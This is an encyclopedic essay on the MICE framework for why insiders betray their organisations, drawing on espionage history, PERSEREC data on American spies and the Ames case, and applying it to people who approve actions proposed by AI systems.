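# Recruitment of insiders through money, ideology, compromise and ego

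## Insiders, approvers and the four motives

Intelligence services sort the reasons people betray a trust into four: money, ideology, compromise and ego, or MICE. The list is widely used by both the officers who recruit spies and the officers who hunt them. It also applies to a newer arrangement, in which a few people must approve the actions AI systems propose before they happen. Any of the four motives might lead one of these people to approve something he or she ought to refuse.

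An insider is anyone whose position gives access or authority that outsiders lack, such as a network administrator. An approver is an insider whose consent an AI system needs before it carries out an AI-initiated action, which is an action the system proposes and would carry out once a human consents. For example, an AI system that handles a company's invoices might receive a message giving new bank details for a supplier. The system proposes to update the account on file and pay the outstanding balance into it, but no money moves until a finance manager, the approver, clicks a button.

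MICE concerns approvers who know or strongly suspect that they should refuse a request but approve it anyway. It does not cover innocent mistakes, such as when a manager is tired or is fooled by a well-forged message.

Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, define the "insider spy" as someone whom an organisation has vetted, cleared and put in a position of trust, and who then chooses to betray it. They observe that organisations do not knowingly hire traitors, and that more often an employee who was sound at the start later runs into circumstances that make espionage look reasonable or even attractive. In their study of why people commit treason, Taylor and Snow (1997) put insider spies at fewer than 0.001 per cent of those with access to classified information. They also note that access comes first, since people cannot betray secrets they cannot reach.

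A recruit is an insider whom the other side approaches, while a volunteer makes the first contact. Intelligence officers call a volunteer who simply turns up a walk-in. Either may have a handler, the officer who directs and looks after the insider. American services call the handler a case officer, which the International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* defines as a staff officer who "manages agents and runs operations". Here "agent" means the insider, not an AI agent, the software that proposes actions such as the supplier payment.

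### What the four letters stand for

The money motive includes need as well as greed. Charney and Irvin put a craving for wealth in the same category as a relative's medical bills or a child's education. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the Americans in Vienna in 1953 to support both a wife and a mistress, as Burkett recounts in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

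Ideology is a conviction about how the world should be, or a commitment to another country or cause that the insider puts before the one they serve. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years without a salary from Cuba.

Compromise means that somebody uses a damaging fact to pressure the insider. The fact can be minor. *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations* (Petkus, 2010) reports that the Soviet secret police used the theft of fence wood for fuel to turn people into informers during the siege of Leningrad.

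Ego is the need to feel important, clever or properly valued. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, asked his handlers for a general's commission in the US Army and wanted a photograph of himself in American uniform.

Writers disagree about what two of the letters in MICE stand for. Many read C as coercion, including Mark Reagan (2014) in *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals*, a glossary for US Defense Department staff. The difference matters somewhat in practice. Compromise usually starts with something the insider did. Burkett describes people who make a mistake and come to believe that only a foreign service can save them from punishment. Coercion needs no misdeed, and the glossary includes threats to relatives abroad under the term. An approver with a spotless record is therefore hard to compromise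 but may still be coerced through a relative in another country.

The meaning of E has varied more. As Charney and Irvin interpret him, Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979, used "ego" to mean a taste for challenge, adventure and excitement. Burkett treats ego and excitement as alternatives and thinks ego is more common, because a double life is mostly dull. The spy has to keep performing in an ordinary job while also doing the secret work. Burkett also puts revenge under ego. Others give revenge its own letter, which turns MICE into CRIME, and Reagan's glossary also records MALICE, which adds anger and lust. Some popular lists use E for extortion, which C already covers.

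Actual cases seldom involve only one of the four motives. Penkovsky called himself a soldier for freedom, but Petkus suspects that he used ideology as a more palatable cover for wounded pride, since his father's service in the anti-Bolshevik White army had stunted his career. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, applies the four motives to companies and finds that most recruits there also act from more than one. Its example is Matthew Lange, a disgruntled former employee of the aircraft manufacturer RAPCO who offered to sell the firm's manufacturing secrets, probably for both money and ego.

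A spy's stated motive is fairly weak evidence of the real one. Petkus notes that many agents take money although anger at the system drives them. František Moravec, who once headed Czech military intelligence, saw the opposite in spies who acted purely for cash and invented a better-sounding reason. The same caution would apply to an approver explaining a bad approval after the fact.

### Where the acronym came from

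Nobody has settled who coined MICE. Charney and Irvin say it seems to have first appeared in Levchenko's memoir *On the Wrong Side: My Life in the KGB* (1988), though the underlying view was probably popular before it reached print. Petkus calls the origin uncertain and quotes Leo D. Carl, a compiler of intelligence dictionaries, who described MICE as a former KGB acronym. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, says the FBI coined it "many years ago".

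Carl's version is reasonably consistent with the memoir, since a KGB major could have learned the four motives in the KGB before he defected. However, the initials spell a word in English but not in Russian, where money is *dengi*. Perhaps the KGB taught the four motives and an English speaker noticed the acronym. The memoir is the earliest printed source that any of these writers name, which is some reason to prefer it, but this doesn't prove that Levchenko invented the list or the acronym.

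None of these accounts describes a study of real spies behind the list, so who came up with it matters less. Charney and Irvin call MICE conventional wisdom with no scientific research behind it. Burkett, who spends most of his article on a replacement, thinks it has outlived its usefulness. It is still used as a set of questions to ask about a person. The four headings don't show how often each motive occurs, and money coming first is no evidence that it matters most, because the order makes a pronounceable word.

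### "Do not try to buy people"

American recruiters did not always think of money first. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime forerunner of the CIA, began work in June 1942 and trained its officers in a hurry. Only two of the 50 blocks of instruction in its Advanced Training School dealt with finding and handling agents. Students did get a list of suggestions, which Burkett reprints. Much of it is about getting to know the person well before saying anything, and it ends with a warning in capital letters: "Do not try to buy people."

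The sentiment was older than the OSS. Robert Baden-Powell, the founder of the Scouts, wrote in 1914 that the best spies took no pay and did the work "for the love of the thing". But the OSS also had a practical reason to rely on patriotism, because its officers worked largely among people living under enemy occupation, who already had a cause. Burkett suggests that as the war turned against the Axis, these people also came under growing pressure from their neighbours to show that they had resisted rather than collaborated.

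During the Cold War, the CIA instead needed officials inside communist governments who had the position and access to betray state secrets, and it could no longer count on an occupying army to give them a motive. The old injunction lost much of its force. Burkett writes that an average case officer today, if asked why people spy, will name the four motives in MICE, with money the first to come to mind.

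Soviet recruiters made a similar shift, starting from ideology. Time's *Spies*, a Cold War magazine article, described how they relied on convinced Communists in the West after the Second World War and later had to fall back on blackmail or money. Charney and Irvin likewise report that ideology lost its appeal before the Cold War ended and that the KGB had to look for other motives. Taylor and Snow, who sorted nearly all motives into money, ideology, ingratiation and disgruntlement, judged that money and disgruntlement were becoming more important.

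Researchers can study only traitors who have been caught. Montes was already spying when Taylor and Snow's article appeared, but the FBI did not arrest her until 2001. Cuba paid her no salary, so a service that expected traitors to be greedy and looked for unexplained cash would have found none.

The history suggests that the motive recruiters favour depends on whom they need and what those people already want. A French railway worker in 1943 and a Soviet colonel in 1953 called for different appeals. Approvers of AI systems would be another population, so neither the OSS rule nor the Cold War habit necessarily applies to them.

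### The recruitment cycle

When an intelligence service targets an insider, it follows a routine that CIA officers call the agent recruitment cycle. One Defense Department definition in Reagan's glossary describes recruitment as a "deliberate and calculating effort to gain control of an individual". Burkett divides that effort into six stages.

Recruitment begins with spotting, in which the service identifies people who could supply what it needs. To find an approver, it would need to know who signs off on what, which some organisations publish. The next stage is assessing, in which the officer checks that the person has the necessary position and access, and starts to form a view of their motives, vulnerabilities and suitability. MICE is mostly used at this stage, to sort what the officer learns.

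Developing is the stage that an insider is most likely to notice. The officer builds a relationship and tests whether the insider will respond to a first, modest request. To the insider, it can feel like a new friendship or a useful professional contact, in which the officer does favours and asks for small ones. Burkett's classic example of a first request is an internal telephone directory. Hardly anyone would call that a secret, but handing it over makes the next request easier to grant, because granting it is consistent with what the insider has already done.

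Recruitment follows when the insider agrees to work for the service. The officer then handles the agent through training, meetings, assignments and debriefings, which may go on for years. Finally, the officer hands the agent over to a colleague or ends the relationship.

Practitioners divide the process into different numbers of steps, but the order hardly changes. James Olson, a former chief of CIA counterintelligence, counts seven, with separate steps for making the pitch and formalising the arrangement, while Petkus combines development and pitch and counts five. Joseph Wippl, who spent 35 years in the CIA, estimated that of every ten agents recruited, eight fall away because they lose their access or tire of the commitment, one becomes a problem and one proves productive. His estimate applies to agents who must keep delivering for years, whereas an approver might have to say yes only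 once.

The scheme's timing is useful to the insider because the developing stage comes before any serious breach. Someone who reports an oddly generous new acquaintance at that stage has little or nothing to confess, but reporting is already harder once they have handed over the telephone directory.

Volunteers skip most of the recruitment process. Petkus describes walk-ins as "in effect recruiting themselves". A volunteer announces his own access, so nobody has to spot him. He arrives with a motive and has already decided to cooperate, so nobody has to cultivate him or work up to a pitch. The service still has to assess him, and with more suspicion, to work out whether he is mentally disturbed or a "dangle", a false volunteer controlled by the other side.

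The recruitment of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was short because the KGB did not have to spot or develop him. In 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, intending to make a single sale and avoid bankruptcy. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him and then tried to win his confidence, mainly by talking about how to keep him safe. Ames wrote out a list of almost every CIA source inside the Soviet Union. Cherkashin needed his skill only to turn a one-time seller into a lasting agent.

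Penkovsky volunteered as well. So did Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, and Elyesa Bazna, the valet who sold the British ambassador's papers to Germany during the Second World War. Volunteers make up a large share of the Americans caught spying, so a security programme that mainly teaches staff to recognise an approach leaves many cases uncovered. An approver who means to volunteer has no approach to report. If there are warning signs, they lie in that person's own debts or grievances, which colleagues are best placed to see.

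## What the records of caught spies show about motive

In 1985 the FBI arrested John Walker, a former Navy radioman who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for nearly 20 years. The Defense Department responded by founding the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which keeps a database of Americans involved in espionage. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) compares 209 people from the database by when they began: 68 started between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s, and 67 between 1990 and 2015.

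Courts convicted most of these people. The database also includes some who defected, killed themselves or received immunity, if the evidence against them was clear. PERSEREC's coders worked from newspapers, biographies and other published accounts, and did not interview the spies. They recorded every motive they could find for each person and ranked the motives when there were several. A strong motive is either a person's only motive or the one the coders ranked first, so everybody in the database has exactly one.

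Herbig's categories only roughly match those of MICE. Divided loyalty, which means putting another country or cause before the United States, covers most of what MICE calls ideology. Disgruntlement is resentment at bad treatment, usually at work, and Burkett would class it as ego. Herbig uses "recognition or ego" only for people who want reward or admiration for their talents. Ingratiation, the wish to win another person's favour, has no equivalent in MICE.

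### Strong motives, person by person

| Strong motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (63%) | 25 (37%) |
| Divided loyalty | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (35%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (17%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) |
| Ingratiation | 5 (7%) | 7 (9%) | 7 (10%) |
| Coercion | 5 (7%) | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 0 |
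| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |

The percentages are Herbig's, and a few are sums of rounded figures. Money was the most common motive in all three periods, but since 1990 it has led divided loyalty by only one person, 25 to 24. Herbig calls the ranking of motives "necessarily a subjective judgment", and if a coder had judged one case differently, the lead would disappear. It is safer to treat the two motives as equally common since 1990.

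The 1980s were unusual because many young enlisted servicemen tried to sell secrets, usually without success. The authorities stopped 29 of the 74 people who began in that decade before they had passed anything on, compared with 6 of the 68 who began earlier. The 63 per cent figure for money therefore partly describes people who were bad at espionage, since it gives someone who never found a buyer the same weight as Aldrich Ames.

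Coercion was the strong motive of five people who began before 1980, and of none of the 141 who began later.

### Counting people instead of motives

Herbig's executive summary gives a much lower figure of 28 per cent for money since 1990, compared with 41 and then 45 per cent in the two earlier periods. These are shares of all recorded motives, although the summary's wording suggests they are shares of people. The coders recorded 134 motives for the 67 recent spies, and 37 of those motives were money. Each person can be counted only once for money, so 37 people, or 55 per cent of the group, had that motive. Dividing every count by the number of people gives a rather different picture of how motives changed over time.

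| Any motive, strong or weak | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41 (60%) | 58 (78%) | 37 (55%) |
| Divided loyalty | 17 (25%) | 18 (24%) | 30 (45%) |
| Ingratiation | 6 (9%) | 12 (16%) | 22 (33%) |
| Disgruntlement | 17 (25%) | 22 (30%) | 20 (30%) |
| Recognition or ego | 2 (3%) | 7 (9%) | 18 (27%) |
| Thrills | 10 (15%) | 10 (14%) | 5 (7%) |
| Coercion | 7 (10%) | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) |

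The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because many people had several motives. Money played a part in 60 per cent of cases in the early Cold War, and its share of cases is only slightly lower in the most recent group, though far below its 1980s peak. Its share of all recorded motives fell mainly because the coders recorded more motives per person, about 1.5 in the first group and 2 in the last. Only 22 of the 67 recent spies had a single motive.

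Spies' motives may have become more complicated, or journalists and prosecutors may have published more about them. The data can't separate these explanations. This matters most for ego, because fuller accounts of recent cases would produce some of its rise from 2 people to 18 even if motives had not changed.

Burkett, citing Herbig's 2008 report, says money drove 47 per cent of the early group and 74 per cent of those in the 1980s. Counting only people with a single motive in the 2017 data gives similar figures, 45 and 76 per cent, so the 2008 figures probably leave out everyone with mixed motives. The same method gives 32 per cent for the 67 people since 1990. Money's share in that group is therefore 28, 32, 37 or 55 per cent, depending on what one counts.

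Together, the two tables also show which motives tend to be primary and which tend to accompany another. Divided loyalty was the strong motive for 24 of the 30 recent spies who had it at all, money for 25 of 37, disgruntlement for 10 of 20, and ego for just 1 of 18. This suggests that the desire for recognition seldom leads anyone to spy by itself, though it may well help persuade a person who already has another reason.

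The case of Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, shows how researchers judge a spy's motives. Bergersen gave information to Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who was collecting it for a Chinese intelligence officer. Bergersen believed it was going to Taiwan. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and promised him a partnership in a consulting firm. Bergersen later denied that money was his motive and blamed his addictions to alcohol and gambling, but a hidden FBI camera in a rental car had filmed Kuo putting a bundle of folded banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Herbig lists his motives as money, then ingratiation with a generous friend, and perhaps equally the recognition and career boost that the partnership promised.

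Ingratiation deserves more attention than it gets in MICE. It played some part in a third of the recent cases, a larger share than either disgruntlement or ego. Nathaniel Nicholson, for example, collected money from Russian officials for his father, Jim, a CIA officer already in prison for spying. Many such people told themselves they were helping somebody, which Herbig observes is "a lot more comfortable" to think about than betrayal.

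### Volunteers and unpaid spies

Herbig knows how 66 of the 67 recent spies got started. Of these, 39 volunteered (59 per cent, which the summary rounds up to 60) and 27 were recruited. Friends recruited eight of the 27, relatives recruited three, and foreign intelligence services recruited the other 16. The recruitment cycle that case officers learn therefore describes how only about a quarter of recent cases began.

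Herbig could establish what 50 of the recent spies were paid, and 34 of them (68 per cent) received nothing. Payment is unknown for another 17, so the share of all 67 who were unpaid could be anywhere from 51 to 76 per cent.

The 68 per cent figure for unpaid spies is better evidence that espionage pays badly than that money is a weak motive. Across all three periods, 94 people received no payment. The authorities intercepted 46 of them before they could deliver anything, and another 24 acted from ideology or divided loyalty and did not ask for money. An unpaid spy may therefore have acted from belief, or may have tried to sell information and failed.

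### Other collections of cases

In 2013 the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), then a British government security adviser, published its Insider Data Collection Study, which covered harmful acts by insiders in general, not just espionage. *Understanding insider threats*, from CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority, draws on the study to warn employers about staff who meant no harm when they joined but whose loyalties later changed. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article in a British police science magazine, cites what is apparently the same study for the finding that people who joined with malicious intent accounted for only 6 per cent of incidents.

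That fits Charney and Irvin's view that most insider spies were sound when they were hired. The police article also objects to talk of "a few rotten apples", because the phrase hides the influence of managers, workload and home life. But this evidence concerns when insiders turn, so it can't confirm Herbig's ranking of their motives. It does suggest that vetting at hiring misses most of the problem. NPSA's *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk*, a case study of the embassy guard David Smith, advises employers to communicate regularly with staff during disruption so that fewer become disaffected.

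Newer American datasets include *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), which examined Defense Department cases from 1985 to 2017. The project also involved PERSEREC and covered much of the same period as Herbig, so it isn't a fully independent check.

The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, for a state or a business. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States and 12 were of unknown origin. Herbig has only 67 people for nearly the same period, because PERSEREC's database is limited to American citizens and leaves out most commercial spying. Her percentages describe a small part of known espionage, but it is the part most relevant to people an organisation has chosen to trust.

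### Who is missing from the records

All these collections contain only spies who were identified. Money probably makes spies easier to catch, which would make it look like a more common motive than it is. Someone selling secrets has to find a buyer, and volunteers still telephone or walk into foreign embassies, although Herbig points out that the press has widely reported that the FBI watches them. Sudden wealth can also expose a spy, as it helped expose Ames. An unpaid spy with an existing contact, such as Montes, avoids both risks. The real share of ideological spies is therefore probably higher than the recorded share, though nobody can say by how much.

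The recent group also lacks its longest-running spies, since anyone who began in 1995 and was still undetected in 2015 isn't in it. PERSEREC was still adding people to the earlier groups decades later. Herbig calls it "heartening" that the share of people who spied for five years or more fell from 37 per cent in the first group to 26 and then 18 per cent. At least part of that fall is probably an illusion, because a person who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015. It is hard to guess how these missing cases affect the mix of motives, since Montes spied for 16 years out of conviction and Walker spied even longer for cash.

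Prosecutors shape the records too. Nearly all the cases in the two earlier groups involved classic espionage, in which someone passes government secrets to a foreign state. In the recent group only 78 per cent did, because the authorities increasingly treated leaks to the press, unregistered work for foreign governments, illegal exports and the theft of trade secrets as forms of espionage. Herbig gives this as one reason for the growth of divided loyalty, along with easier contact with people abroad and more employees with foreign ties in sensitive jobs. Some of the apparent change in why Americans spy therefore comes from the government's choices about whom to charge.

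Because spies' own explanations are unreliable, Herbig prefers evidence of motive from the time of the crime. For some spies, though, the only evidence available is a later explanation.

Successful blackmail might be the biggest gap in the records, because neither the blackmailer nor the victim wants the secret to come out, and a victim who complies quietly may never attract attention. But defendants facing years in prison have every reason to say they were coerced, and coders found any trace of coercion in only 4 of the 141 people who began spying after 1979. This suggests that coercion was rare among the spies who were caught.

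Whether coercion was also rare among uncaught spies depends on how many there are and how well they hide. If, for illustration, another 67 Americans have spied undetected since 1990, as many as the known cases, then 25 of them would have to have been coerced for coercion to have played a part in a fifth of all 134 cases. Only 2 of the known spies were coerced, so uncoerced spies would have been about eight times as likely to be caught as coerced ones. That is possible, but it is a lot to assume without evidence. It is more likely that coercion is undercounted but still uncommon.

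*Economic Espionage*, a study by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes an experiment in which employees not accused of any wrongdoing received three messages based on real ones from foreign recruiters, each more explicit than the last. Employees reported no more than 39 per cent of such incidents. The experiment doesn't measure willingness to spy, because ignoring a message is not the same as accepting an offer. But it means that security staff may never hear of most approaches, including those that fail. Without knowing how many people refused money, flattery or threats, nobody can calculate which of these works best.

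### One aggrieved insider in 12,500

Herbig counts what share of spies had a particular motive, but a security officer needs to know what share of employees with that motive will spy. When betrayal is rare, these two proportions can be very different, even if the records of spies are complete.

Grievance can be common among insiders who betray their organisation and still be a poor predictor of betrayal. In a hypothetical organisation of 1,000,000 insiders, 100,000 are aggrieved. Ten insiders betray the organisation in a given year, and 8 of them are aggrieved. That is 8 out of 100,000 aggrieved insiders, or 1 in 12,500.

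Grievance is still informative in this example. Among the 900,000 contented insiders there are 2 traitors, or 1 in 450,000, so an aggrieved insider is 36 times as likely to turn. But that risk is still only 1 in 12,500. A much better test wouldn't solve the officer's problem either. If it caught all 10 traitors and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of everyone else, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, or roughly 1,000 for each traitor caught.

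Real espionage rates make prediction at least as hard. Ursula Wilder makes the same point in an article in the CIA's journal, also called *The Psychology of Espionage* (Wilder, 2017). She counts 20 arrests for espionage in 1984 and 1985 combined, and treats that number as unusually high. For comparison, about 1.2 million top secret clearances were active in 2015. She writes that so few cases don't provide enough statistical power to predict who in an organisation will become a spy.

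Lang (2019), who directed PERSEREC, similarly concluded that no single, reliable and valid model exists for predicting individual insider threats. He also ranked malicious insiders as the least common kind, after people who break security rules because they are careless or poorly trained and people who bend them for convenience.

Herbig's study also lacks a comparison group of employees who had the same access but stayed loyal. We know that 55 per cent of recent spies wanted money, but not what percentage of their loyal colleagues did, and that percentage could easily be higher. Without that comparison, the fact that a motive is common among spies doesn't prove that it makes people spy.

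Grievances and debts still have some use as warning signs. They justify measures that would be worth taking even if the person were loyal, such as a conversation, help with debt or a fair hearing for a complaint, but they are a poor basis for accusing anyone.

### Burkett's alternative to MICE

Burkett instead objects that MICE teaches case officers to look for weaknesses and control people through them, which leads officers to misread their own agents. An agent who spies out of conviction may feel like hired help if the officer assumes he only wants money. Burkett would replace MICE with RASCLS, which stands for reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment, liking and social proof. These are six principles of persuasion that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described in his work on how salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters get others to agree.

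Reciprocation is the sense of obligation that follows a favour, and even an apparent concession can trigger it. Cialdini once hesitated when a Boy Scout offered him a five-dollar circus ticket. The boy suggested a one-dollar chocolate bar instead, and Cialdini bought two, although he says he doesn't like chocolate. The boy seemed to have made a concession, so Cialdini felt he should make one too.

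Commitment is the wish to stay consistent, which makes the internal telephone directory a useful first request. Burkett's other example is American airmen captured in the Korean War. Their interrogators first had them admit that life in the United States was imperfect, then write this down, expand on it and defend it. Some eventually confessed on film to dropping germ bombs. Burkett attributes the confessions to these small written steps, not to threats or torture.

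The other four principles are simpler. People tend to comply with someone who appears to have a powerful organisation behind him (authority), and they value an opportunity more if it is about to vanish (scarcity). They trust people who resemble and praise them, and hearing that others have already done the same thing reassures them. An approver could meet several of these at once in an urgent request from someone who seems to be at head office and mentions that two other managers have already agreed.

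Burkett uses the six principles of RASCLS to reinterpret old cases. MICE would attribute Pyotr Popov's spying to money. Burkett adds that Popov also spied because his CIA case officer, George Kisevalter, reminded him of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. Kisevalter helped Popov look competent at his job in Vienna, which left Popov indebted to him, and encouraged Popov's belief that the Soviet state had betrayed the peasants. This explains better than money alone why Popov continued to spy.

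It is less clear that RASCLS is better supported. Burkett says that its principles rest on decades of experiments, which is an advantage over a list with no research behind it. But those experiments concerned everyday influence, and Burkett does not compare insiders who agreed to spy with insiders who refused. His reading of Popov, like the MICE reading it replaces, was made after the event. Herbig accepts that a favour creates pressure to return it, but adds that the return may be quite innocuous.

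MICE names what an insider wants or fears, while RASCLS describes how another person can persuade the insider. Herbig treats Cialdini's principles as impulses that work beneath conscious motives such as debt or revenge, which seems more sensible than choosing one list over the other. RASCLS explains less about why volunteers such as Ames come forward than about why they continue.

### Personality, crisis and opportunity

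Wilder tries to explain why one person becomes a spy when colleagues in the same position don't. She draws on case studies, including those from Project Slammer, in which American intelligence agencies interviewed and assessed more than 40 imprisoned spies. She argues that entering espionage requires a dysfunctional personality, an acute crisis and an easy opportunity.

She uses "personality" to mean traits such as thrill seeking, a sense of entitlement or a desire for power, in someone who lacks the calm or sense of responsibility to keep them in check. The crisis narrows the person's attention to the immediate problem, so espionage looks like a logical way out. Opportunity requires access to secrets and a customer, preferably one who makes spying seem safe.

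These conditions worsen one another. A difficult personality tends to lead to more broken relationships, lost jobs and debts, and each crisis makes the difficult traits worse. Some intelligence services deliberately aggravate a target's troubles, for example by increasing his debts. According to Wilder, strength in any of the three areas lowers the risk.

William Kampiles fits her account well. He joined the CIA in 1977, aged 22, as a watch officer in its operations centre, but he had wanted to be a case officer and considered the job beneath him. After his managers told him he had to stay in it for two years, he smuggled out a top secret manual for a spy satellite. He resigned under pressure and then sold the manual to the Soviets in Athens for $3,000. He imagined that the CIA would be impressed and send him back to them as a double agent. A letter he wrote to a former colleague led the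 FBI to him, and he received a 40-year sentence.

Kampiles told the FBI that he spied for money, glamour and excitement. MICE can describe those motives, but it can't explain why he spied when other young officers who wanted a better job and more pay did not. Wilder attributes this to immaturity, meaning that Kampiles acted on a fantasy and expected everyone else to play along. That explanation is more informative, although it too comes from examining a man after his arrest.

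Personal crises can be hard for colleagues to see. Jim Nicholson, a senior CIA officer, had a solid middle-class income and a career that appeared to be going well, so a manager checking for bankruptcy or poor appraisals would have found nothing. Privately, he felt humiliated that he had no savings and couldn't give his children a more affluent life. He then volunteered to spy for Russia.

Wilder acknowledges most of the limits of her account. Her conclusions come only from people who got caught, and hindsight makes warning signs seem more obvious than they were. Most people with troubled personalities never commit a crime. She also restricts the article to spies who seem mainly self-interested. This excludes many people with divided loyalty, which was the strong motive in 24 of Herbig's 67 recent cases. Montes, for one, would fit the model poorly.

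She also reports that after the Ames case the CIA asked 1,790 randomly chosen employees what leads people towards espionage. They put emotional troubles first, including thwarted ambition, anger, lack of recognition and loneliness. Drug abuse and illicit sex came second, and crises over matters such as debt and work third. These are opinions, and the employees had just watched a colleague's treason dominate the news. Their placing of debt in the last group is still striking, because by Burkett's account the average case officer thinks of money first.

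### What the list is good for

MICE can be defended fairly well against these criticisms. It lists what a recruiter can appeal to, and such a list can be useful and complete without predicting who will betray. Lang found no model that reliably predicts individual betrayal, so it would be unfair to fault MICE alone for failing to do so.

Money, ideology, compromise and ego cover the recorded motives reasonably well. If disgruntlement counts as ego and divided loyalty as ideology, the four categories include the strong motives of 60 of the 67 recent spies. The other seven acted mainly to ingratiate themselves. Part of this fit comes from defining ego so broadly that the category tells an investigator rather little.

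The defence works only while people use the list for this modest purpose. An employer who marks staff as risks because they have debts or strong political views is using MICE to predict who will spy, and because spies are rare, most of the people flagged will be innocent. The list also applies only when someone is making an appeal, and nobody is appealing to most volunteers when they decide to spy.

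The four letters of MICE are a decent start for briefing approvers, because they can prompt a person to notice an offer of money, a call to a cause, a threat or unusual praise. Herbig's data suggest adding a fifth prompt, for a friend, relative or partner who asks for help. The wish to please someone played some part in a third of recent cases, and such a request may not feel like recruitment.

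## Money

Money played a part in more than half of the American cases since 1990, but the spies wanted it for different reasons. Some were in need, some were greedy, and others treated money as a measure of their worth, as Jim Nicholson seems to have done when he felt humiliated at having no savings. Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, describe a crude version of this last motive among the young hackers who bribed customer support staff at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. An investigator told Weiss and Roberts that such hackers "bring their high scores into the real world", the score being the amount of money they steal.

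Higher pay should help most when the motive is need, because a need has a definite size. It is still wasteful, because if one approver in 50 has a $40,000 medical bill, a general pay rise large enough to cover it also goes to the other 49. A loan or hardship grant would be far cheaper. Greed has no such limit, so a rise may only postpone the problem. Pay can satisfy people who see it as a sign of worth, but they usually judge it by comparison, so an approver who feels poor beside his colleagues will feel just as poor if they all get the same rise.

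It is often hard to tell which of these motives an insider has, partly because one can turn into another. Aldrich Ames began with debts of a known size, but seven years later he was short of money again, even though the KGB had paid him more than $1.8 million.

### Aldrich Ames

Most of the public details of the case come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), which draws on interviews with Ames after his arrest. In September 1983 the CIA put him in charge of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, where he could access the agency's cases involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. A month later he separated from his first wife. He agreed to pay her $12,600 in instalments and to take on $33,350 of other debts, $45,950 in all. He also had a car loan, rising credit card bills and a new partner, Rosario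 Casas, with whom he hoped to start a family.

Ames feared bankruptcy, although he later told the committee's chairman that it was "not a truly desperate situation" and that he had overreacted. He planned to sell the KGB the names of several Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA. The CIA believed that the KGB controlled them, so the KGB presumably knew the names already and would gain nothing from them.

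On 16 April 1985 Aldrich Ames left an envelope at the Soviet embassy in Washington. In it he described two or three of these cases and asked for $50,000. To prove who he was, he enclosed a page from an internal CIA directory with his name highlighted. He had an excuse to be there because the CIA had approved his meetings with Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat he was supposed to be assessing as a possible source. Ames said he figured he was finished once Chuvakhin gave him the cash over lunch on 17 May.

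Four weeks later he gave Chuvakhin documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources on Soviet affairs. Over the following years he betrayed many more, and the Soviet authorities executed ten of the agents the CIA lost.

Ames and the KGB disagree about how he came to name the informers in its ranks. According to a memoir by Cherkashin, who handled Ames at the embassy, he presented his request for the CIA's most valuable secrets as a way of protecting Ames. In the passage Burkett quotes, Cherkashin told Ames that his security was the KGB's "one concern" and that it would follow any rules he set. He then asked how the KGB could protect Ames from informers in its own ranks without knowing who they were. Ames wrote down the names, tore out the page and asked only that these people not find out about him.

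Ames, however, told investigators that nobody in the KGB had asked him for the June documents or promised him more money for them. His version is slightly easier to believe, because it puts more of the blame on himself, while Cherkashin was selling a book whose subtitle calls him the man who recruited Ames. But Ames also compared those weeks to sleepwalking and said he couldn't reconstruct his thinking. He had no reason to fear exposure until he had made the first sale, and both men agree that one motive for handing over the June documents was to get rid of the people best placed to expose him.

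Money soon mattered again when, late in 1985, the KGB told Ames it was setting aside $2 million for him. He said he hadn't asked for the money, but it sealed his cooperation. He also collected between $20,000 and $50,000 in cash at most meetings. By May 1989 the KGB had paid him over $1.8 million and was holding another $900,000. Together these make up the $2.7 million that Burkett gives as the price of his treason. Ames never received all the money Moscow promised. In November 1993, three months before his arrest, the Russians told him they were keeping $1.9 million for him.

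Between April 1985 and November 1993, Ames spent at least $1,397,300, while his take-home pay totaled $336,164. He paid cash for a $540,000 house in Arlington, Virginia, and drove a Jaguar, which he later replaced with a newer one. Even so, he wrote to his handlers in June 1992 that his "most immediate need" was money, and complained that he had to sell investments to meet his expenses. A loan from his employer in 1984 might well have prevented his first sale of secrets, but by 1992 probably no government salary would have satisfied him.

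When Aldrich Ames was posted to Rome from 1986 to 1989, his colleagues talked openly about how much he spent, but he had let them believe that his wife, Rosario, came from a rich Colombian family. In November 1989 a CIA employee who knew that her family wasn't wealthy reported him. Within two months a search of Treasury records had turned up three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, nobody took over his work, and when he came back his managers gave him other leads to follow.

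The same investigator had recently looked into another employee who was spending far more than his salary, and the money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance. This may have made the story about Rosario's family easier to accept. Ames also passed lie detector tests in 1986 and 1991. Until the second half of 1992, investigators did not have enough of his bank records to see that many deposits matched his meetings with Chuvakhin.

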